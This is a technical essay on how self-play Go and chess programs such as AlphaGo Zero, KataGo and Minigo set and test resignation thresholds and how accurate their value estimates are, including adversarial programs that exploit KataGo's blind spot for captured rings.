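AlphaGo Zero resigns clearly lost games to save computation. If resigning avoids the last 60 moves of a game, at 1,600 visits per move, it saves 96,000 visits, or about 24 seconds of search. Over 22,500 such games, this saves 540,000 seconds, about six days of search on a single machine. Resigning also keeps the training data from including too many positions where the winner is already obvious.

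A false resignation mislabels every position in the game, including opening positions reached long before the mistaken forecast.

AlphaGo Zero plays 25,000 games in each batch and allows resignation in 90% of them. If all 22,500 of those games end in resignation and 5% of the resignations are false, 1,125 games have the wrong winner. At 200 positions per game, those games produce 225,000 wrong labels. The network trains on the latest 500,000 games, which at the same rate would include 22,500 with the wrong winner.

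False resignations only turn the resigning side's wins and draws into losses, so the errors don't average out over many games the way ordinary noise in self-play results does.

For example, suppose the side to move would win 4% of games from a type of position, so the correct value is −0.92. With a threshold of −0.9, the program resigns there whenever it can. Only the continuation games, 10% of the total, can end in a win. The winning rate in the training data is therefore 0.4%, and the network learns a value of about −0.99. Yet only 4% of the resignations are false, which is within AlphaGo Zero's limit.

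The error is smaller in earlier positions. If a position leads to a guaranteed win half the time and to one of these 4% positions the other half, its true winning chance is 52%, but the win rate in the training data is 50.2%.

The lower values could also make the next network resign sooner. A position with a true winning chance of 6% might resemble the 4% positions closely enough that its value falls below the threshold too. The program would then resign there, and training on those games would lower the value further. An adjustable threshold limits this, because the program lowers it if too many resignations turn out to be false.

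A badly mistaken forecast can do more damage. Suppose the network gives the side to move in a complicated fight a value of −0.95, a winning chance of 2.5%, when the true chance is 40%. That side resigns in 90% of the games that reach this fight. It wins 40% of the rest, or only 4% of all the recorded games. This is close to the mistaken 2.5%, so training on these results does little to correct the estimate. The error is visible only when the win rate is measured separately for the games that were played on.

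If 20% of games were continuation games, as in McGrath and colleagues' version of AlphaZero, the recorded winning chance would be 8%, still far below 40%. McGrath and colleagues also sampled at most 30 positions per game on average. This limits how often the network trains on any one wrong result but doesn't change the share of games with the wrong winner.

In chess, if the program resigns a game it would have drawn, the label is −1 instead of 0. This error is smaller than the one from resigning a game it would have won, which changes the label from +1 to −1.

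### Finishing every game with less search

KataGo never resigns in self-play, which avoids false results. When a game is nearly decided, with the losing side's win rate below 5% for five consecutive turns, KataGo searches less and records fewer positions for training.

Wu defines λ = p / 0.05, which falls from 1 to 0 as the win rate falls from 5% to 0%. The paper gives the new visit limit as λn + (1 − λ)N, where n is the limit for a fast search and N the limit for a full search. This appears to have the two limits the wrong way round. As printed, the formula gives more visits as the position gets worse, although Wu says that the purpose is to finish the game faster. The intended formula is probably

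visit limit = λN + (1 − λ)n

The chance of recording a position for training is

0.1 + 0.9λ

For most of KataGo's main training run, n was 200 and N was 1,000. At a win rate of 2%, λ is 0.4. The limit is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 200 = 520 visits, and the chance of recording the position is 46%. The printed formula would give 680 visits.

| Losing side's win rate | Visit limit | Chance of recording |
|---|---|---|
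| 5% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4% | 840 | 82% |
| 2% | 520 | 46% |
| 1% | 360 | 28% |
| 0% | 200 | 10% |

Both adjustments affect only the full searches, which are a quarter of the total, because the fast searches already stop at 200 visits and are not recorded. The average number of visits per move falls from 400 to 280 at a win rate of 2%, and to 200 at 0%.

Wu writes that playing on with fewer visits per move takes only slightly more compute than resigning. The difference depends on how long lost games continue. If a game is decided after 200 moves at an average of 400 visits, another 60 moves at 200 visits add 15% to its compute. At 400 visits, they would add 30%. KataGo also has two rules that shorten the end of a game. After several passes in a row, it forbids moves inside provably safe territory, and it slightly favors passing when playing on would leave the score unchanged.

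The main benefit is that KataGo trains on actual game results. It uses its forecast to decide whether to record a position before the game ends, so leaving out positions doesn't favor either result. Suppose the losing side has a true winning chance of 2% across 10,000 fully searched positions. KataGo records about 4,600 of them, and the losing side goes on to win from about 92 of those, which is still 2%. If KataGo had resigned in all of these positions, the training data would contain none of these wins.

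Training can also correct a mistaken value estimate. If the true winning chance is 40%, about 40% of the recorded positions will be labeled as wins, and training will raise the estimate. The correction is slower than usual because KataGo records fewer of these positions. The shorter searches may also change some results, since both sides play the rest of the game slightly worse.

Wu writes that when games are played to the end, the developers don't need a system for monitoring false resignations. Finished games also provide the score and ownership labels used to train KataGo, and even their last moves give it practice in gaining points.

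### How a chess program stopped learning to win endgames

Very long endgames can fill self-play training data with noisy positions. To prevent this, an earlier version of Braun's program searched late positions less deeply and left them out of its main training data. As a result, its self-play neglected the ends of games. During the worst period, about one ply in seven was ineligible for training.

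The network therefore had little practice in turning a winning position into checkmate, and the short searches did not make up for it. Many games reached the program's length limit before either side won. Go games tend to end as the board fills up, but a chess player with a large advantage can make harmless moves for a long time without winning.

A game that reached the limit had no result, so the program took the root value from the previous move's search, which was often short, and turned it into a label for the whole game. As with a false resignation, an error in that estimate affected every recorded position.

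Poor endgame play then led to more unfinished games, and their unreliable labels made the policy and value estimates worse, so the network finished even fewer games. At the worst point, 27–32% of games reached the limit, and 36–38% of new training positions had substitute labels. The share of positions was higher probably because unfinished games were longer and contributed more positions.

Replacing the old data did not necessarily undo the damage, because the network had already learned from the bad labels and went on to play the games that supplied the new data.

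Braun had tested search values as substitute labels on 2,282 positions by playing the games on to see who won. A search at the cutoff predicted the results better than a count of the remaining pieces, with a Brier score (a squared error for probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.444 against 0.491. With a later network and 1,144 positions, the gap was wider, at 0.193 against 0.388. Using search values as labels was therefore not the mistake in itself. The tests searched the cutoff position, but the failing program reused a search from one move earlier.

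Braun's final version runs a full search on the last position of an unfinished game and converts the resulting value v into probabilities. It assigns |v| to a win for the side that is ahead and divides the remainder equally among a win, a draw and a loss. A value of +0.7 becomes an 80% chance of winning, 10% of drawing and 10% of losing. A value of 0 becomes one-third for each result, even if the position is a certain draw, so the label is still only a rough substitute for a result.

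Braun also restored full searches in the endgame and put those positions back into the training data. The program began to finish its games again, but Braun had changed the length limit, the resignation settings and the preference for quick wins at around the same time, and did not test which changes were responsible.

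## Measuring how often resignation gives up a winnable game

When a program resigns, the game counts as a loss, and the data don't show whether the program would have recovered. To identify mistaken resignations, Silver and colleagues switched off resignation in 10% of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and let the program play them to the end.

### How the test works

In a continuation game, AlphaGo Zero plays on after reaching the resignation threshold. If the side that would have resigned wins, the game counts as a false resignation. The program adjusts the threshold to keep the share of false resignations below 5%.

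A batch of 25,000 games includes about 2,500 continuation games. If one side reaches the threshold in all of them and 5% of those sides go on to win, the margin of error on the measured rate is about 0.9 percentage points. If a side reaches the threshold in only 500 of them, the margin is about 1.9 points. Either sample is large enough to show whether the threshold is badly wrong.

The program must choose the continuation games without regard to how they are going. Braun's chess program marks them when it creates them. A continuation game is then just like an ordinary one until a side reaches the threshold, so the error rate in the continuation games is a fair estimate of the rate in the others. If the program continued only the games that still looked close, it would overestimate the rate of false resignations.

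The same continuation games can test many thresholds, because the program stores the value at every turn and can later check where each threshold would have ended the game. A game that ended by resignation at −0.90 can't show what a threshold of −0.95 would have done, because the moves that might have brought the value down to −0.95 were never played. In continuation games, the program can also count the moves after the value reaches a threshold to measure how much play resignation would have saved.

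Silver and colleagues define false positives as "games that could have been won if AlphaGo had not resigned", but they measure only whether AlphaGo Zero did win after playing on against itself. If it played on and lost a position that a better player would have won, they count the resignation as correct.

### What the 5% is a percentage of

The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the test in only a few sentences. It doesn't state the thresholds the program ended up with, the rate of false resignations it achieved, or what the 5% is a percentage of.

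Suppose a side reaches the resignation threshold in 500 of 2,500 continuation games, and 20 of those 500 sides go on to win. Those 20 false resignations are 4% of all resignations. A Go game with a fractional komi has exactly one winner, so the 2,500 games have 2,500 winners, and 0.8% of them would have resigned.

A 5% limit therefore allows at most 25 false resignations out of 500 if it applies to resignations, but up to 125, or a quarter of them, if it applies to eventual winners.

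The share of resignations that are false shows how reliable a decision to resign is. The share of eventual winners who would have resigned shows how many training games have the wrong winner. In the example, about 180 of the 22,500 games in which AlphaGo Zero can resign would have the wrong winner.

The two rates are closer when most games reach the threshold. This is probably usual in Go, because the losing side's value tends to be very low by the end of the game. In chess, many games end in draws without either side coming close to resigning, so the choice of denominator matters more.

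### What calibrated forecasts predict

The rate of false resignations can also test calibration. Suppose that whenever a side's forecast is 5%, that side wins 5% of the time, whatever has happened in the game so far, and that the same holds for every other forecast. If the side resigns the first time its forecast is 5% or lower, then

share of false resignations = average forecast at the moment of resignation ≤ 5%

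The rule uses only information the forecast already accounts for, so it can't single out games in which the forecast is too low. This is a case of the optional stopping theorem.

The actual rate should usually be below 5%, because forecasts often drop well below the threshold in one turn. After a blunder, for example, a side's forecast may fall from 12% to 2%. If half of all resignations come at 5% and half at 2%, then 3.5% of them should be false.

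The condition "whatever has happened in the game so far" is stronger than ordinary calibration, which compares forecasts with results across all positions. Suppose one side's forecast chance of winning falls to 5% in each of 100 games. In 80 of them, the forecast stays there for 20 turns and the side loses. In the other 20, it stays there for four turns, then recovers, and the side wins. The side therefore wins from 80 of the 1,680 positions with a 5% forecast, or 4.8%, so the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. Yet if the side resigned when its forecast first reached 5%, 20% of its resignations would be false, because each lost game contributes more positions than each won game but only one resignation.

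Random errors in the search cause a similar problem. Consider a side whose true winning chance stays at 20% for 40 turns. On each turn, there is a 2% chance that the search wrongly returns a forecast below 5%. The chance of at least one such error over the 40 turns is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%

More than half of these sides would resign, and a fifth of those resignations would be false. The first low forecast is often a random error, and the program resigns before it can correct it. If the errors were independent, requiring three low values in a row, as KataGo does in matches, would reduce the chance of resigning to about 0.03%. But the same network's errors in similar positions are rarely independent.

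A program that adjusts its threshold can compensate for both problems by lowering it, so readers need to know the threshold to interpret the error rate. If a program lowered its threshold to −0.98, a forecast of a 1% chance of winning, and 5% of its resignations were still false, its forecasts at those moments would be at least five times too low. With the same error rate at a threshold of −0.9, its forecasts could be about right. AlphaGo Zero's published limit on the error rate is consistent with either case.

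### The test in other programs

Several other projects used continuation games and published more details. Minigo is an independent attempt by Go enthusiasts to replicate AlphaGo Zero, and its developers described their training runs in a log called *Results*. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's replication. For Leela Zero, Olsen (2017) wrote *resign_analysis.py*, a program that measures the effect of different resignation thresholds. Braun gives the most complete account, for chess.

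| Program | Share of continuation games | Resignation threshold | Limit on false resignations | Percentage of what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 10% | Not published | 5% | Not stated |
| ELF OpenGo | Not stated | Adjusted during training | 5% | Not stated |
| Minigo | 5%, then 20%, then 10% | −0.8 to −0.95, later −0.5 to −0.7 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Leela Zero | 100%, then 20% | – | Chosen by the user of Olsen's program | All games |
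| Braun's chess program | 20% | Adjusted, −0.99 to −0.70 | 2.5%, including a margin for chance | Resignations |

The shares of games that Leela Zero played without resignation come from Minigo's log. According to the same log, Leela Chess Zero was still playing all its games without resignation in 2018. Disabling resignation in every game prevents false resignations but saves no computation.

#### Minigo

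Minigo's first run had no continuation games. In the second run, which began in December 2017, the developers looked at how close eventual winners had come to resigning and set the threshold at about −0.9. For example, if 5% of eventual winners had a value below −0.9 at some point, that threshold would make 5% of them resign.

This method can slightly overstate the problem, because a winner's lowest value may come after the opponent's value has fallen below the threshold, when the opponent would ordinarily have resigned. The method has a more serious flaw without continuation games, because a side whose value falls below the current threshold resigns and loses, so no winner's value can have fallen that low.

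Late in the Minigo run, the developers switched off resignation in 5% of games to check the threshold. *Results* describes the threshold as having been "pretty accurate", but the log gives no error rate. Minigo was playing about 7,000 games per network at the time, so each network had about 350 games without resignation. Even if a side reached the threshold in all of them, a measured error rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points.

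In May 2018, after progress stalled in two runs, the developers raised the share to 20%. They suspected that with only 5%, the program might lose its skill at endgames, or underestimate its chances more and more as it trained on its own early resignations.

Continuation games can last two or three times as long as games that end in resignation, so playing more of them adds many positions from after the outcome was clear. If they are twice as long and make up 20% of games, they supply a third of all positions. Minigo's developers limited this effect by training on four positions from each game regardless of length, but they still came to think that 20% was too much and went back to 10%. The next run produced clearly stronger networks, but they had changed several other settings too, so it is unclear from the log how much the lower share helped.

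A contributor named Seth reversed the results of randomly chosen training examples and found that reversing 5% was enough to greatly affect the error of the value estimate. If AlphaGo Zero's limit on false resignations is a share of eventual winners, it allows almost 5% of results to be wrong. False resignations may do more harm than random reversals because they always record a loss for the side that was behind.

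#### Measurements that arrive too late

In a September 2018 run, Minigo's false-resignation rate "began to swing wildly out of control". The developers had set the value of untried moves to 0, which spreads the losing side's search across many poor moves. They blamed this setting for the swings, but the timing of the test made them worse.

Whenever a new network was ready, all the machines began using it at once. The 90% of games that allowed resignation were shorter and finished first. By the time the continuation games showed that the threshold was wrong for the new network, most of its other games had already ended under that threshold. The developers stopped the run after three days. They suggested playing the continuation games first as one remedy.

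At that stage, a person read the error rate from a graph and edited a settings file by hand. Since each setting stayed in effect for some time, the developers tended to choose a cautious one. A later run, labeled v14 in the log, used a database query instead, which cut the delay from hours to minutes. That run got past random play much faster than earlier ones, and the developers thought the up-to-date thresholds were probably the reason.

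ELF OpenGo had a similar delay. Tian and colleagues report that training produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes, while a self-play game took about an hour. Games switched to the newest network mid-game. A side could therefore reach the resignation threshold under one network and finish the game under one several versions newer, so the result was not a clean test of either network.

Counting only the first continuation games to finish would bias the measurement toward short games. A side that recovers from a bad position probably needs a long game to do it, so the count would include too few false resignations. Tian and colleagues warn about the same bias in their matches between networks, where it would arise from starting 1,000 games and counting only the first 400 to finish.

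#### When one side resigns too often

ELF OpenGo used AlphaGo Zero's limit of 5% and updated its resignation threshold with what Tian and colleagues call a "sliding window quantile tracker". A quantile is a cutoff below which a given share of values falls, so the program may have tracked the lowest values of eventual winners in recent games, much as Minigo's developers did. If so, its 5% would be a share of eventual winners.

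Early in training, the limit did not stop Black from resigning too soon, because the network overestimated White's chances. These resignations reduced the variety of games to learn from and could have biased the network further toward White. ELF OpenGo counteracted this by training on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White, and the value estimate recovered. Equal sampling keeps Black's wins from disappearing from the training data, but it doesn't correct the results of games that Black wrongly resigned.

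A single error rate for both sides can hide a much higher rate for one of them. Suppose Black wins 300 of 1,000 continuation games and White wins 700. With resignation on, Black would have resigned 45 of the games it won, and White 5. The overall error rate is 5%, but it is 15% for Black and 0.7% for White.

Olsen's program for Leela Zero would show the difference, because it reports results separately for games won by Black and games won by White. It reads games played without resignation and finds the first turn on which either side's winning chance, measured after its best move, falls below a chosen threshold. If that side went on to win, the program counts a wrong resignation. It ignores later turns, since the game would have ended there if resignation had been allowed. It also calculates how much shorter resignation would have made the games.

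The program divides the number of wrong resignations by the total number of games, including games where neither side would have resigned. In the earlier example, it would report 0.8% rather than 4%. A user can also enter a maximum error rate, and the program will search for the highest threshold that stays within it.

A higher threshold can cause fewer errors, so that search, which assumes otherwise, may not find the best threshold. Suppose the eventual loser's winning chance falls to 8% on move 80, and the eventual winner's falls to 4% on move 100. With a threshold of 5%, the winner would resign, but with a threshold of 10%, the loser would resign first. Such cases are probably uncommon.

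#### Why Minigo could resign so early

Minigo's tuned resignation thresholds were between −0.5 and −0.7 in v14 and the run after it, up from between −0.8 and −0.95. A side could now resign with a forecast 15% to 25% chance of winning. The change followed a switch to treating untried moves as losses in the search, which also made the networks much stronger and their forecasts more decisive.

With a resignation threshold of 25%, fewer than a quarter of resignations may be false. If most forecasts drop from about 40% to below 5% when the game turns, a threshold of 25% leads to resignation in nearly the same games as one of 5%. The forecasts may also have been too high for losing sides. *Results* doesn't give the error rates for these thresholds, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

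### Braun's calibration procedure

Braun had to choose a resignation threshold for a program whose search discounts distant results, so its values can't be read directly as winning chances. Braun measured the error rate for a range of thresholds and used the results to choose one.

One game in five is a continuation game. For each threshold from −0.99 to −0.70, the program finds the continuation games in which a side would have resigned. The error rate is the share of these hypothetical resignations in which that side went on to win or draw.

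A threshold is acceptable only if it has at least 100 hypothetical resignations and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is no more than 2.5%. If the true error rate were higher than the bound, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so few errors.

#### How much evidence the bound requires

With the exact binomial method, the upper bound after n hypothetical resignations and no errors is

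1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100, this is 2.95%, which is above the limit. Even a perfect record over 100 cases would not be enough, and the program would need 119. Any errors raise the requirement:

| False resignations | Cases needed for an upper bound of 2.5% | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 0% |
| 1 | 188 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 250 | 0.8% |
| 10 | About 675 | 1.5% |

Braun does not specify the type of bound, and the choice affects whether the smallest samples pass. For 100 cases without an error, the Wilson method gives about 2.6%, still slightly too high. The Jeffreys method gives about 1.9%, which would pass. The minimum of 100 cases would therefore matter with the Jeffreys method but not with the other two.

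The methods differ less with larger samples. Under the exact bound, at most six of 500 hypothetical resignations can be errors, or 1.2%. If AlphaGo Zero's limit applies to resignations, it would allow 24 errors in the same sample. Braun's rule is therefore much stricter than the difference between 2.5% and 5% suggests.

The final run played about 3.25 million games and published 817 network updates, one every 4.4 minutes. That gives an average of about 800 continuation games per update, so enough evidence could build up quickly if a good share of those games reached the threshold and finished normally.

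#### Tightening quickly and relaxing slowly

The program can lower the threshold immediately when the evidence supports it, but can raise it by at most 0.01 per update. Raising it from −0.99 to −0.70 therefore takes at least 29 updates, or a little over two hours at the average pace.

This makes sense because wrong results in the training data do more harm than some wasted computation. The slow increase also keeps one lucky batch of games from causing a large change.

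Braun's plot of the run still shows periods when the measured error exceeded the 2.5% limit. The program can only react to finished games, and by then it may be using a network that evaluates the same positions differently. The plot shows errors only for periods when resignation was on, which suggests that the program sometimes turned it off, perhaps because no threshold qualified.

A threshold can also pass the check by chance. A 95% bound is reliable for one threshold chosen in advance, but this program checks a range of thresholds after every update. If a threshold's true error rate were just above 2.5% at all 817 updates, and each check used new games, it would still pass about 40 times. Testing several thresholds at once makes a chance pass more likely, although the results are closely related because they come from the same games.

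#### Games without a result

Braun leaves out continuation games that reach the length limit, since nobody knows how they would have ended. This is reasonable, but it may make resignation look safer than it is. In such a game, one side seemed to be losing badly, but the other failed to win in time, so a draw is more likely than in a game that ended quickly in checkmate.

For example, suppose one side would have resigned in each of 1,000 games, but play continues. Of these games, 900 finish, and the side that would have resigned wins or draws 10 of them. The measured error rate is 1.1%, with an upper bound well below 2.5%. But if that side would have drawn 30 of the 100 unfinished games, the true rate is 4%. This underestimate would have been worst in Braun's earlier program, in which up to 32% of games reached the limit.

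The measured rate also depends on where the games start. About half of the games in Braun's final run began from saved positions that search had not found to be clearly won or lost. The rate from that run is the right one for choosing its resignation threshold, but the same threshold could produce more or fewer errors in games from the normal starting position.

### What a low error rate leaves open

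AlphaGo Zero adjusts its resignation threshold to meet the 5% limit, so meeting it is weak evidence that the forecasts are good. Almost any forecast that is usually lower for losing sides than for winning ones could satisfy the limit with a low enough threshold. The error rate measured on the games used to choose a threshold also tends to be too low, since the threshold may have met the limit partly by luck. A fairer test would fix the threshold first and then measure its errors in new continuation games played by the same network.

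The test also checks only the lowest forecasts. A network could be accurate at −0.95 and badly wrong at −0.3 or +0.4, where most of the difficult choices between moves arise. Even for low values, the test detects only excessive pessimism. If a network gave a side a 20% chance in completely lost positions, the program would resign less often and waste some computation, but it would make no false resignations.

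Both players in a continuation game use the same network. If the network treats a group of Black's stones as dead when one unusual move would save it, Black resigns in an ordinary game. In a continuation game, Black plays on but probably misses the saving move, so White wins and the test counts the resignation as correct. More continuation games would not reveal the mistake unless the search happened to find that move.

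Outside opponents can find such weaknesses. The adversarial program in *Adversarial policies in Go* exploited a flaw that several Go programs seem to share, and it beat ELF OpenGo in 3.5% of their games even though ELF OpenGo searched with 80,000 visits per move.

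## Where the estimates are wrong

Continuation games compare an agent's forecasts with its own later results. Researchers have also compared the forecasts with exact solutions and deeper searches, and tested them in games against opponents who play very differently from the agent. Some of the errors they found would be almost impossible to detect in self-play.

### Later results of the same agent

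In Braun's test of search values on unfinished chess games, the sign of the value correctly predicted the winner in more than 98% of the games that had one, at both an earlier and a later checkpoint.

The Brier scores were less impressive, at 0.444 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.193 for the later one. With three possible results, the score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of one-third for each result scores 0.667.

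A value can have the right sign but the wrong size. Braun's usual conversion into probabilities turns a value of +0.3 into a 53% chance of winning and +0.9 into 93%. If that side wins, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.33 and the second 0.007. The Brier score also includes draws, which the 98% figure excludes. A value of 0 converts to one-third for each result, so it scores 0.667 even if the game ends in the draw that the search predicted.

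Braun also reports the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. It fell from 0.756 to 0.374, so the geometric mean of that probability rose from 47% to 69%.

Part of this improvement may have occurred because the later positions were easier to predict or because the later network played them out more reliably. The piece count that Braun used for comparison does not change with training, yet its Brier score also improved, from 0.491 to 0.388. The search values' score improved more than twice as much, so the search values probably became better forecasts too.

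Whether an agent resigns depends on the size of its value estimate as well as the sign. Suppose an agent is certain to lose from two positions but values them at −0.3 and −0.95. Both estimates have the right sign, but with a resignation threshold of −0.9, the agent resigns only in the second position.

Continuation games are essentially the same procedure as Braun's test, so they would expose this kind of error, but only if someone compared all the value estimates with the results, not just those near the resignation threshold.

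### Exact solutions in small games

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check the value estimate in every legal position. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on it for 500,000 games. The agent learned to play perfectly, but many of its value estimates were badly wrong.

Grupen and colleagues measured the squared error of the network's value estimates. An estimate of 0 is never off by more than 1, so an error above 1 means that the network favored the wrong player. An error above 3 means that it strongly favored the wrong player, for example by giving a won position a value of −0.75. About 4% of all positions had errors above 3.

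The errors were worst in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited during training. The average generalization error, which measures how well the estimates carry over to such positions, was 1.44, higher than it would have been for a network that always output 0.

The agent could play perfectly despite these errors because even a short search often reaches the end of a tic-tac-toe game, where the actual result replaces the estimate. The policy can also be right when the value is wrong. In one position, the network's policy picked a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function allows this contradiction because it has separate terms for the policy and the value, and neither penalizes a disagreement between them.

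Boige and colleagues compare a network's value estimates with an exact solution. This standard can be unfair for a network that learns to forecast imperfect play, but that objection is weak here because an agent's value estimate should not predict a loss when the agent plays the winning move.

#### Finding bad estimates in larger games

Grupen and colleagues also studied Connect Four and 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe. These games have too many positions to check one by one, so they made a trained agent play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its search rated lowest. This led to positions that normal self-play would avoid. They then compared the agent's estimates near the end of each game with exact results.

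The value estimates had a squared error above 1 in 10,241 positions collected from 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 from Connect Four. The average errors were 2.63 and 2.36, respectively. These averages cover only positions above that threshold, so they don't show how common such errors are.

#### Training against the errors

Grupen and colleagues propose a remedy, VISA-VIS, that changes training in two ways. On randomly chosen turns, the agent picks its move using the value estimates one move ahead instead of the search. A wrong value then leads the agent to play moves it otherwise would not have, and to reach positions that can correct the value. The program also rotates and reflects each position and swaps the players' pieces, then adds to the training data the version whose value is most inconsistent with the original's.

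In ordinary tic-tac-toe, this cut the average generalization error from 1.44 to 0.64 and the share of positions with errors above 3 from about 4% to 0.6%. In the difficult positions from the larger games, the average error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 and from 2.36 to 1.29.

The results in the larger games are less impressive than they look. Each of those positions is a win for one side, because the error on a draw can't exceed 1. Always predicting 0 would therefore give an error of exactly 1, which is lower than VISA-VIS's. The comparison also favors VISA-VIS, because Grupen and colleagues chose the positions based only on AlphaZero's mistakes. The tic-tac-toe results don't have this problem because they cover every position.

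VISA-VIS also reduced the disagreement between policy and value. To measure this, Grupen and colleagues turned the values of the positions one move ahead into move probabilities and calculated their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the search probabilities. In the difficult Connect Four positions, the divergence fell from 0.975 to 0.425.

This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because values between −1 and +1 can't produce very confident probabilities. If one of seven moves wins and the other six lose, perfect values give the winning move only a 55% probability. A search that gives it 100% then has a divergence of 0.59, although the values and the search are both right.

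Continuation games would miss most of these errors. They start from the same positions as other self-play games and follow the same kinds of moves, so they rarely reach the positions where the errors occur. Starting games from random legal positions would help. A version of AlphaZero trained that way had almost no large value errors in tic-tac-toe, but Grupen and colleagues note that the method does not scale to more complex games.

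### Exact solutions in Go endgames

Nobody can solve full-sized Go, but some endgames split into small areas that a program can solve separately before combining the results. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 endgame puzzles by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

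The tests also included modified versions of the puzzles, with the areas clearly separated, and two larger sets of positions. One set contained every position that came up as the solver played out nine of the modified puzzles perfectly. The other came from simplified parts of a single large puzzle. The results below are for a strong KataGo network.

| Positions | Number | Correct moves without search | Correct moves with 100 visits |
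|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one large puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The larger sets are much easier. Many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original puzzles have only one or two. The positions also get simpler as a perfect game goes on.

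Husna and Müller then had KataGo, with 500 visits per move, play full games against the solver. KataGo held on to the win in 90.8% of games that started from the perfect-game positions, and in all games from the parts of the large puzzle. The 90.8% doesn't measure the accuracy of its forecasts, because KataGo can choose a winning move and still misjudge its chances.

The value estimates are wrong in two puzzles. In one, White has only one winning move. KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at less than 40% after every move, including the winning one, even with more than 200,000 search visits. After the first 25,600 visits, almost all the rest went to a losing move.

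In the other puzzle, four moves win. KataGo chose one of them after about 1,600 visits, but a longer search lowered that move's value and switched to a losing move. The estimated chances stayed high for winning and losing moves alike, so the search had little basis for choosing between them. Across the harder puzzles, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell as searches got longer. Husna and Müller cite earlier work on Leela Chess Zero, in which a short search sometimes replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one.

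Unlike ordinary games, these puzzles often contain long corridors of nearly equal value, and half a point decides the winner. KataGo often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. In an ordinary game this usually wouldn't change who wins, so self-play gives KataGo little training on such small differences.

A continuation game would probably not reveal the error in the first puzzle. KataGo's 40% estimate is far above its resignation threshold, so it would play on anyway, but it would choose a losing move. If Black then won, the low estimate would look reasonable. Only a game that included the winning move could show that White had been winning. In the second puzzle, playing on would expose the overestimate if Black found the right replies.

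### Opening positions after deeper search

When no exact solution exists, a much longer search by the same program can still expose mistakes in its value estimates. KataGo's opening books for 9-by-9 Go store evaluations of millions of positions. A 2026 expansion made the data about 70% larger, and *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes which evaluations changed.

Most opening lines rated as draws in the older books remained draws. (Draws are possible in Go if komi is a whole number.) The estimates for many inferior moves moved closer to 0% or 100% as the search went deeper. Some positions changed from winning to losing, but they were all relatively deep in the tree. According to the post, no major opening line was known to have reversed.

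Many of the larger changes affected moves that had looked almost as good as the best ones. Their win rates were close to a draw but several percentage points below the preferred move, or their score predictions were noticeably worse. A poor score prediction can therefore indicate that a win rate is unreliable. The changes went in both directions. In one line, a move rated worse in the older book became a possible draw, although its predicted score still suggested a problem.

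The post recommends finding the cause of a disagreement by opening both books at the same position, then playing Black's moves from the book that is more optimistic about Black and White's moves from the other. These moves eventually lead to the tactic that the books evaluate differently.

A single continuation game would reveal such an error only if it included the decisive tactic, and ordinary self-play searches each position far less than book construction does. But even the larger books share KataGo's systematic errors. If the network misjudges every position in which a tactic appears, a longer search can give the same wrong estimate with higher confidence.

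### Opponents trained to beat the agent

Wang and colleagues looked for such blind spots by training programs to beat KataGo. Each adversary plays its training games against a fixed version of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. When searching, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's policy to predict the replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to a strong KataGo network, training starts against older, weaker networks and gradually moves to stronger ones.

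The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules, which count stones that human players would remove as dead. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can't change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the protected version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary used 600 visits per move in these matches:

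| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing rule in the first two matches but not in the others. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two matches were short, so the true win rate at 10 million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. Even so, search clearly helps, though it does not solve the problem.

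The adversary loses to human amateurs because they recognize the threat to the ring, which KataGo misses. Wang and colleagues also cite another team's attack on a private copy of AlphaZero, which won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

#### What KataGo predicted before losing

For most of a typical game against the second adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it fluctuated before settling on a loss. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo won only 45 of the 1,052 games.

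The adversary's forecasts changed more slowly and were less confident. This makes sense because its network was trained on games between these two players, while KataGo's network was trained on games KataGo played against itself.

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing a position containing a ring with one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the same parts. This links those parts to the error but doesn't explain how the network computes the wrong value.

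People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional win almost every game. Others have used similar attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other strong programs.

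#### Whether the defenses held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily. The adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits per move.

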